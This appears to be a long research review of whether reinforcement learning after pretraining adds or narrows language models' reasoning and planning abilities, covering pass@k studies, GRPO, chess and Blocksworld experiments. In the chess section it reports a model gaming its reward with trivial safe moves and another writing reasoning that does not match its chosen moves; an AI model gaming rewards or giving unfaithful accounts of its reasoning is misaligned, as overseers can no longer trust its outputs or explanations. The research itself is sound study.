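The writer Gwern has argued, in an online discussion of GPT-4's exam scores, that such abilities are hidden rather than lost. The tuned model scored 9 points lower than the base model in calculus, and he suggests that pushing it out of its usual chat behaviour and back towards the base model's might recover those points. He grants that this is unproven, but he expects the tuned model to retain all the base model's abilities because OpenAI's training seems to include some ordinary text prediction to maintain knowledge, regularisation can keep the tuned model close to the original, and large models have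 enough spare capacity to learn to chat without overwriting anything.

The calculus score is a poor example because a difference of four questions may not be a loss. His reasons don't depend on it, but each has a gap. InstructGPT's training included pretraining text, and the model still trailed GPT-3 on three of the benchmarks. OpenAI has not said whether it trained GPT-4 in the same way. Regularisation usually means the KL penalty, and in the InstructGPT experiments a stronger penalty did not fully restore the reading scores. A model with spare capacity doesn't need to forget, but training changes whichever weights raise the reward, and the objective doesn't restrict those changes to the spare ones.

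Li and colleagues' retraining experiment is the most direct evidence against Gwern's argument. If the tuned models had kept all their skill at predicting text and merely stopped using it, further training on that kind of text should have restored it fairly easily, but they remained behind. Still, the largest models in the experiment were probably much smaller than GPT-4, and Gwern's argument depends partly on size. Perplexity also penalises a model for any badly judged probability, even where its first choice is right, so a model could keep a higher perplexity long after it had regained every ability that a user would notice.

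The final gap matters, but so does how quickly a tuned model relearns compared with a similar model that never had the skill. If the tuned model catches up with its base model on Blocksworld after 50 solved examples, while the comparison model needs 5,000, the tuned model must have kept most of what it needed to solve these problems.

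## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers extends the base model

RLHF might fail to create planning ability because the base model has no such ability to strengthen, or because raters reward the wrong plans. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers removes the second problem, since a program marks each answer and gives no reward for a wrong one, however fluent. If this training can't add reasoning that the base model lacks, RLHF probably couldn't have added it either, even with more careful raters. If it can, RLHF may have failed because its reward was inaccurate.

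The results are much weaker evidence on whether RLHF erodes abilities. Most of the studies trained models on maths or code, rewarded only correct answers and often dropped the KL penalty, so a loss of ability in one of them could come from something that RLHF doesn't involve.

### Where base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training, using pass@k with a large k. For maths, they used base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had already applied reinforcement learning to these base models without supervised fine-tuning first. The six benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME24, 30 problems from a hard American competition. The maximum k was 128 or 1,024, depending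 on the benchmark.

With one sample per problem, the trained models did better than their base models. As the number of samples (k) increased into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. On AIME24, two models with especially strong training started nearly 30% ahead of their base models, which still overtook them.

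A small example shows how the pass@k curves can cross. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The trained model's average pass@1 is 45%, against 5% for the base model. But the trained model's average pass@k can never exceed 50%, while the base model's exceeds 50% at k = 14 and reaches 99.9% at k = 128.

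Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentages at several points in training.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
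| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly fell. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by the equivalent of about 36 problems. This pattern looks more like overfitting to the 2,000 training problems than an unavoidable effect of reinforcement learning. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three finished with a slightly higher pass@256 on the test problems than the base model.

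Average scores can hide which problems a model gained or lost the ability to solve. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a list of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never had, but failed on four that the starting model had solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that researchers always report such losses alongside the final score.

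Yue and colleagues conclude that the training sharpened what the base models could already do and narrowed the range of problems they could solve. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its word choices varied as much as the base model's didn't close the gap between the two at high k. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. The penalty is weak at protecting uncommon answers, which explains why it might not improve pass@128 but doesn't explain the drop.

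They also found that the base model assigned low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, and inferred that the base model could have written them. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token with a one-in-a-million chance raises perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution.

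Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning of a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 beat its base model at every k. The test can therefore detect a gain in coverage, and later training can produce one when another model supplies the solutions.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for short training. It examines 29 GSM8K problems on which a 1.5B maths model's most probable answer was wrong before reinforcement learning but right afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 samples. Much of the benefit came from a more reliable answer format, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

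But coverage doesn't always shrink. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 checkpoints. Its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 samples rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still call this sharpening because the model could already find nearly all the solutions at the start. Their probes of its internal activity also detected reasoning mistakes about equally well throughout training.

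### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Scoring only final answers can overstate a base model's reasoning ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that reasons badly may do better than that, because faulty reasoning can still rule out many wrong numbers.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each solution several times. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but under the stricter count the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025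 at every k up to 1,024.

The other benchmarks support the reply less well. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, which left little for training to improve. On Minerva, the trained model did no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues think this is because it was trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva has physics problems and free-form answers.

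They also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning that the program never checks. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20%. Sound solutions then earn more on average, so training makes them more common. Some faulty reasoning remains, because a faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward. Well into their training run, many correct answers to the easier questions still came from flawed reasoning.

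Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing. They removed the AIME24 problems that the 7B base model occasionally got right without any reasoning, and the curves on the remaining 18 followed a similar pattern. They then read the solutions to the hardest solved problems. Excluding one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25.

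These checks show that some of the base model's successes weren't lucky guesses, but six competition problems are too few to establish how many were. The automatic judge covered far more solutions but may have made more mistakes. It might also favour the trained model's solutions if they resemble its own, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions on difficult problems by hand.

Programming offers a better test, since a program is unlikely to pass every test case by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there. But their coding runs started from models that had already been tuned in other ways, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to those models, not to a base model. In planning tests that use a validator, a plan is also unlikely to pass by luck.

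### Problems that give no training signal

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely.

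If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems a model would need to learn from to go beyond what it can already solve.

Problems that the model already solves in some attempts have the opposite weakness. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100% on it, so further practice can't noticeably raise that score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of standard training goes to such problems, and that this narrows the model's answers without adding to what it can solve. On this view, a model whose pass@256 falls may still have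 learned to solve some new problems, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. That alone isn't strong evidence of a new ability, because a rare success can easily be missing from one set of 256 samples and appear in the next.

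Their second experiment tests the explanation more directly by training the model only on problems where all eight of its current answers were wrong. Its pass@256 on harder benchmarks rose above the base model's. This required a reward that, unlike GRPO's, still penalises wrong answers when the whole group fails. Training included no correct solutions to those problems while they were in the training set. It only made the model's usual mistakes less likely, which left more probability for other answers.

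A refined version of the method raised pass@256 slightly on two of four benchmarks, from 96.2% to 96.6% and from 80.9% to 81.1%, and left it unchanged at 78.5% on a third. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues have good evidence that the narrowing is avoidable, but much weaker evidence that the model learned to solve new kinds of problem.

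Cai and colleagues instead used a teacher to help the model. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 samples, and had the teacher write solutions to 20 of them. They briefly trained the model on those solutions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with ordinary GRPO. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is large for so few examples, but it can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, since the teacher's solutions may have contained what the model lacked.

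### Longer training on an unfamiliar puzzle

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used no teacher. They built puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small new programming language, so no model could have seen programs in it during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

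The starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000. Training with a reward for complete solutions failed for the reason Cai and colleagues give.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. After about 100 steps, the model still produced complete solutions only rarely, and they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved under 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

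This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability, at least for practical purposes. Someone who stopped training after 400 steps would have concluded that it couldn't. But the experiment doesn't compare the result with a base model, so we don't know whether Qwen3's base version could have solved the puzzles with good prompts. The learned skills were also limited. In separate tasks about bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

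Preference training could provide something like partial credit. Raters can prefer one failed plan to another, so a group of failures still produces a training signal. That would help only if raters preferred the plan closer to working rather than the one that read better.

### Thin coverage in pretraining

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen's pretraining data contained, so it is hard to tell whether a skill is new to the model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, December 2025) avoided this problem by training small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems generated for the study.

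Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos. Problems that require more arithmetic operations are harder. In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations) and tested each resulting model on problems with 2 to 20 operations. An answer counted only if every step was correct.

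On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42%, and the gains were consistent when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Those problems were just beyond the pretraining range, but the base model could still solve some of them. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's "edge of competence". Training on the easiest or hardest range was less effective.

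They concluded that reinforcement learning extends a model when pretraining has not already covered the task heavily and the training problems are difficult but not out of reach.

This would explain most of the disagreement. Standard maths benchmarks resemble much of what Qwen2.5 probably saw in pretraining, so training on similar problems mainly made its existing solutions more frequent. The Manufactoria puzzles were new and at first too hard, but partial credit brought them to the edge of what the model being trained could solve. Chen and colleagues got a better pass@256 when they stopped training on problems the model could already solve.

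But the explanation needs an independent measure of coverage. Without one, a researcher could blame heavy coverage for any failure to improve and credit thin coverage for any success. The experiment is also far from ordinary practice, since it used one type of arithmetic and models hundreds of times smaller than those Wen and colleagues tested.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often a particular setting for the word problems appeared in the pretraining data, and included only the simplest two-operation problems in that setting. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The models could combine familiar steps into longer solutions, but only if pretraining had included the basic steps.

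*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how improving familiar steps can make new problems solvable. The chance of getting a whole solution right is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, and 256 samples have only a 0.4% chance of including a correct solution. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model succeeds in about 8% of attempts, and 256 samples almost certainly include one.

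By the test in this example, training created the ability to solve the whole problem, but it did so by sharpening the model's existing ability to do each step. Whether training counts as creating an ability or sharpening one therefore depends partly on whether researchers score whole solutions or single steps. A base model that nearly always fails at long plans may still have most of the skills they require.

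### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

If coverage matters, the same training should have different effects at different points in pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* comes close to testing this. It is the June 2026 study that found answers narrowed only when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained copies of each checkpoint on school maths problems, using reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or one after the other.

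After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model was shown no worked solutions after pretraining. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the reported results are from the runs that improved.

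The gains were weaker on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to the pretraining data helped more than making the model four times as large. The larger model started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. This fits the finding that a model needs the basic skills before reinforcement learning can build on them.

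The researchers argue that supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, prevents a model from finding new solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink in maths models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Those base models had much more pretraining, so they may have had less left to discover. The largest k in the 2026 study was also only 32, and a base model that trails there might still catch up at several hundred samples.

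Part of the rise in pass@1 and pass@32 may also come from better answer formatting. The prompts for the base checkpoints included eight solved examples because those checkpoints couldn't reliably follow instructions. The prompts for the trained versions included none, and training had rewarded correctly formatted answers.

The study also measured abilities outside maths. On six general benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem instead of one did not prevent the loss. One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from another source, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, which keeps it closer to how it already writes.

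The fine-tuning data contained only maths solutions, so the broader mixture that developers use for chat models may do less harm. Still, without a checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, researchers could mistake such a loss for damage from RLHF.

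## Planning problems and chess as training experiments

Most experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities use maths. A few studies instead train models on planning tasks (path-finding, block-stacking and chess) and control at least one training stage. Programs rather than people supply all the rewards, so these studies can't show how human preferences affect planning. They do show at which stage a model picks up planning ability and how a later stage can weaken it.

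### The first step of a path

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan describe a simple path-finding task that ordinary next-token training fails to teach. The graph is a star, with several arms running out from a central point. A small one has three arms:

- S → A → B → C
- S → D → E → F
- S → G → H → I

The prompt lists the nine links in random order and gives S as the start and F as the goal. The answer is S, D, E, F. The names change between problems, so memorising paths doesn't help.

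Only the choice of D requires planning. S leads to A, D and G, so the model has to trace the path back from F to E to D before writing anything. After D, each point has only one outgoing link, so the model can look up the next point in the list without considering the goal.

During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, so D is already given when it learns to write E. It soon learns to follow links, which gives the right answer everywhere except at the first step. To get that step right, it would have to learn the whole backward search at once, because learning only part of it wouldn't improve its predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models ended up guessing the first step. With three arms, a model that guesses finds the goal a third of the time, even though it gets 78% of the tokens after S right in training.

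When the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, they learned the task easily because each step only required following one link. The models could represent a solution, but they didn't learn it when the hardest step came first.

This is one way a base model could lack planning ability, however much text it was trained on. The argument applies mainly to models that must answer immediately. A model that first writes "F comes from E, and E comes from D" turns one hard step into several easy ones, and pretraining text includes worked reasoning of that kind.

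### Learning the links of a fixed graph

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* uses a single graph that never appears in the prompt, so the model has to learn the links from example paths alone. The model is a one-layer transformer, far smaller than any practical language model, and the main graph has 100 points. Training covers about a fifth of the start–goal pairs, with ten random paths for each, and the test uses the other pairs.

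The researchers assume that the model's next step depends only on the current point and the goal. They prove that the best solution for supervised fine-tuning is then to copy the frequencies in the training paths. If eight of the ten training paths that passed through P on the way to T went next to Q, the model will go to Q 80% of the time. If no training path passed through P on the way to T, the objective doesn't favour any choice. The model may have seen P lead to Q in one path and Q lead to T in another, but the objective doesn't require it to combine the two.

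A real network might still combine them because of how it stores the links. But in the experiment, further fine-tuning on the same paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, raised it.

With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for any other, a policy-gradient step has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the valid paths the model has just produced. Its advantage over fine-tuning on the original examples comes from exploration, because the model tries paths that weren't in those examples and trains on the ones that work. The model can therefore get better at planning without a teacher, if some of its attempts succeed.

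The model's answers also became less varied, even after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. The researchers sampled 100 answers for each pair and counted the distinct valid paths, which eventually fell to one. All valid paths earn the same reward, but if chance produces one slightly more often, training makes it more likely, and nothing corrects the imbalance. As variety disappeared, accuracy on new pairs began to fall too. A KL penalty kept more of the variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

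Another experiment bears more directly on erosion. Reinforcement learning included some pairs from supervised fine-tuning and some new ones, but left out others the model had already learned. Without a KL penalty, the model learned the new pairs well and gradually forgot the ones it no longer practised. A strong penalty made it learn new pairs more slowly, and a very weak one best balanced learning new pairs with retaining old ones. Reinforcement learning can thus damage planning even when its reward is never wrong. The tests used only the model's most probable answer, so the forgotten paths might still have appeared in repeated samples.

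The study also tested Q-learning, in which the model estimates the value of each possible next step. Developers rarely use it for language models. With a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for each illegal step, Q-learning kept the variety of paths and did better than policy gradient on new pairs. With a reward only for complete valid paths, accuracy fell almost to zero.

In a check on Blocksworld, the researchers treated each of the 73 arrangements of four blocks as a point and each legal move as a link. They trained on 50,000 paths and examined which links the model's weights represented. Supervised fine-tuning missed some of the rarer moves, although every move appeared in the data. Policy gradient captured the moves better, and Q-learning captured nearly all of them.

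This tests whether the model knows the legal moves, not whether it can plan. Every pair of arrangements was in the training data, and the researchers did not compare plan accuracy. The puzzle is also small enough to memorise, since four blocks have only 73 arrangements, compared with about 59 million for ten blocks.

### Reinforcement learning without enough chess knowledge

The graph models started from scratch, whereas a real language model begins with what it learned in pretraining. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and to Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt described a chess position and listed the legal moves. One version of the training rewarded only the puzzle's best move. Another based the reward on a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after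 each move, so a good second choice also received some reward.

The graded reward generally worked better than the all-or-nothing reward, which failed completely for two of the three models. But every model stalled after reaching about 25–30% of test puzzles solved, compared with 66.5% for chess models rated 1800. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on about 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became more thorough, but neither got past the earlier limit, and Llama did worse than before.

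Hwang and colleagues attribute the limit to missing chess knowledge. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the models ever wrote the resulting position correctly. When the researchers removed the list of legal moves from the prompt, the models learned nothing useful from reinforcement learning.

In one of the printed answers, White has a queen and no rooks, but the trained 7B model's reasoning mentions two queens and a rook. The model then loses the queen by taking a pawn that Black can defend, when it could have taken an undefended rook. A model that can't keep track of the board has little chance of comparing lines of play.

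The researchers also tested base and instruction-tuned versions on choosing the better of two moves.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 52.4% |

Instruction tuning probably raised the scores in the table by teaching the models to answer the question, not to play chess. The tuned versions barely beat the 50% that a coin toss would score. The base versions scored below 50%, most likely because many of their answers named neither move or broke the required format.

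Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone may be unable to make up for missing knowledge. That is plausible, but training lasted only 150 steps of 128 positions each, a single pass through the 19,200 training positions. On Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, the model solved almost nothing for about 550 steps before it suddenly succeeded. A longer run might have got past 30%, especially with the graded reward.

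### Adding chess knowledge by fine-tuning

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to give a model more chess knowledge before reinforcement learning. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which made a legal move in only 8% of positions when the prompt didn't list the legal moves. They fine-tuned copies of it on different data mixtures of 15 million tokens each, then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on 8,000 examples.

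The table shows four of these runs. Quality is the average rank a chess engine gives the model's legal moves, from 0 for the worst available move to 1 for the best. Random legal moves would average about 0.5.

| Main fine-tuning data | Legal moves, before → after RL | Quality, before → after RL | Trivial moves after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's written reasoning about moves | 34% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.52 | 55% |
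| The best move, with no explanation | 44% → 93% | 0.64 → 0.71 | 31% |
| The best line of play | 48% → 85% | 0.62 → 0.63 | 64% |
| Best moves plus a mixture of other data | 60% → 90% | 0.60 → 0.71 | 14% |

In the first row, reinforcement learning more than doubled the rate of legal moves, but their quality fell almost to that of random play. The researchers classed over half of the moves as trivial. The model had apparently learned to earn reward by playing safe, legal moves. Part of the fall in quality may have another cause. If the model played legally before training only in positions it understood, its legal moves would have looked better than its overall ability warranted.

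In models fine-tuned on best moves, reinforcement learning improved both the legality and the quality of moves. The choice of fine-tuning data therefore strongly affected what reinforcement learning could achieve. Across the experiments, a model's scores after fine-tuning predicted its scores after reinforcement learning.

More explicit instruction in planning did not always help. Training on a dataset that described a chess engine's search in words, including the opponent's replies and the lines the engine rejected, made the model worse. When the researchers trained a small model on this dataset, it learned to predict 71% of the tokens with near certainty, because most of them belonged to stock phrases. Much of the training had therefore gone into learning the wording rather than learning to choose moves.

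In larger runs, Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared training on single best moves with training on best lines, each containing four to six half-moves and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. Final scores were similar. After reinforcement learning, however, the model trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that didn't match the move it chose, according to a language model judge. The model trained on lines mostly kept its reasoning consistent.

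This matters for tests that use written reasoning as evidence of planning. The single-move model may have recognised a good move immediately and then written an unrelated explanation. Consistent reasoning is better evidence of lookahead but not proof, because a model can also write a plausible line of play to justify a move it has already chosen.

The best model, trained on about 120 million tokens before reinforcement learning, beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b on several of the study's tests, though it did poorly in full games against o3. Later training can evidently add a good deal of chess skill with the right data. All the experiments started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, so they don't show whether that earlier tuning helped or harmed its chess.

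### Chess models with controlled pretraining

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, controlled every stage of training. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, using up to about 52 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with written lines of play and applied GRPO, rewarding a solution only if every move was correct. To prevent the models from recalling answers, they removed every game that contained a position from the puzzle sets.

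The main analysis covers 36 reinforcement learning runs with models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. The better a model had predicted human games in pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after reinforcement learning. The correlation between models' rankings on the two tasks was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a lot. Models with more pretraining also tended to improve faster.

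Ten of the runs used models with 20 million parameters and different amounts of pretraining. The researchers used each model's learning curve to estimate the score it would reach with unlimited reinforcement learning. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with better pretraining had higher limits. These limits are extrapolations, but they are good evidence that reinforcement learning builds on skill from pretraining and does not make up for weak pretraining. If the same holds for language models in general, poor planning after tuning may come from limited coverage of planning in pretraining rather than damage from tuning.

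Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in every run. Pass@16 rose for the smallest models but stayed nearly flat, and sometimes fell slightly, for larger ones. To find out why, Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely moves. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely, which made some correct moves harder to find. This may be because 70% of the training puzzles came from the two easiest groups, and patterns that worked there carried over to harder positions where they fail.

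Some of the promoted moves, which the researchers describe as nearly absent before training, would count as present under a pass@k test. A move with a 4% probability has about a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples. But if a puzzle requires three such moves in a row, the model solves it only about once in 16,000 attempts. Training that makes each move more likely could therefore make the puzzle solvable in practice.

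The models wrote their reasoning as lines of moves, so the researchers could also measure how far ahead they looked. Reinforcement learning improved their lookahead more through better candidates than through deeper search. The models considered more alternatives and chose better among them, but their lines stayed about as deep as before, and they still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

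These models were trained only on chess and had a vocabulary of 81 tokens, so the numbers may not apply to ordinary language models. In a smaller test with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on maths text, more pretraining again led to higher scores after reinforcement learning. None of the models had preference training, but researchers could test its effect by fine-tuning one of the chess models on human preferences for unrelated text and measuring how much of its chess ability remained.

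### What happens when the prompt supplies a plan

If a model fails because it can't devise a plan, giving it one should help. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* on maths problems, where a plan is an outline of the main steps. GPT-4.1 wrote the outlines from known solutions. The researchers tested Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and SparkleRL, the versions they trained from it by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first.

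Training on 40,000 problems raised the average score on five benchmarks from 35% to 65%. A second stage, which used hard problems with parts of the solution in the prompt, raised the average to 67%.

Supplying a plan lowered the base model's scores on four of the five benchmarks and raised its score on GSM8K, the easiest. The trained models' scores stayed about the same or rose slightly, except on AIME24, where the second-stage model fell from 50.4% to 47.9%, a difference of only six answers out of 240.

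Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps models form and follow their own strategies, and that a plan based on a human solution may not suit the models. Following such a plan could lead them to miss special cases, and they sometimes did better by writing Python code instead. If so, a valid plan can lead a model to replace a method it uses well with one it uses badly.

The prompt already supplied most of the plan, so the base model must have had trouble carrying out the steps or using the extra text. The drop therefore doesn't show that it is poor at planning. A second experiment suggests that the trouble was with using the text. When the prompt supplied relevant facts and theorems instead of a plan, the base model's average fell by 5.4 points, while the trained models gained about 4. A clash of strategies can't easily explain that fall, because a list of theorems doesn't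 impose a strategy.

Poor instruction-following is therefore the more likely explanation, though it may not be the only one. A base model has not been trained to handle an outline between the question and the answer. Reinforcement learning trained it to answer questions, with an extra reward for correct formatting. But the outline helped on GSM8K, so extra text doesn't always confuse the base model. On the other benchmarks, the base model may also have lacked the skill to carry out harder steps.

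Adding irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from the longer prompt. Giving the base model solved examples that each include an outline would show whether it can use a plan once it has seen how.

The researchers also broke each problem into smaller questions and counted it as solved only if the model answered them all correctly. Under this rule, the second-stage model's score on AIME24 fell from 50.4% to 17.5%, and the base model's fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. They see these drops as a weakness in handling the parts of a problem, but a single wrong answer is enough to fail a problem under this rule.

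### Reasoning models on Blocksworld

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Kambhampati's group gave it the 600 Blocksworld problems from the earlier tests. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that, without a solved example in the prompt, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the problems with ordinary names and 52.8% with misleading ones. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 had solved about a third of the ordinary problems and one of the 600 with misleading names.

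The result disproved the claim that models trained on text could not solve ordinary Blocksworld problems of this size. But o1-preview was still not a reliable planner, solving about 24% of problems with 6 to 20 blocks. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all the problems in the study, usually in a fraction of a second.

The same tests included Llama 3.1 405B, an open model without o1's reasoning training. It solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems but under 1% of those with misleading names. Its tuning had included DPO, so a model can have preference training and still score much higher than GPT-4. The comparison also suggests that better pretraining and ordinary tuning can greatly improve scores on familiar puzzles, but that problems with misleading names require something more. Llama and o1 differ in many ways, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning training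 made the difference.

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on harder problems from the International Planning Competition, written in PDDL. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established classical planner. All three models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, but the losses were smaller than those reported for earlier models. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results probably understate what current systems can do.

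The remaining gap in performance between ordinary and disguised problems suggests some dependence on familiar words. But a model that solves many problems whose actions have unfamiliar names is probably not just retrieving plans from its training text.

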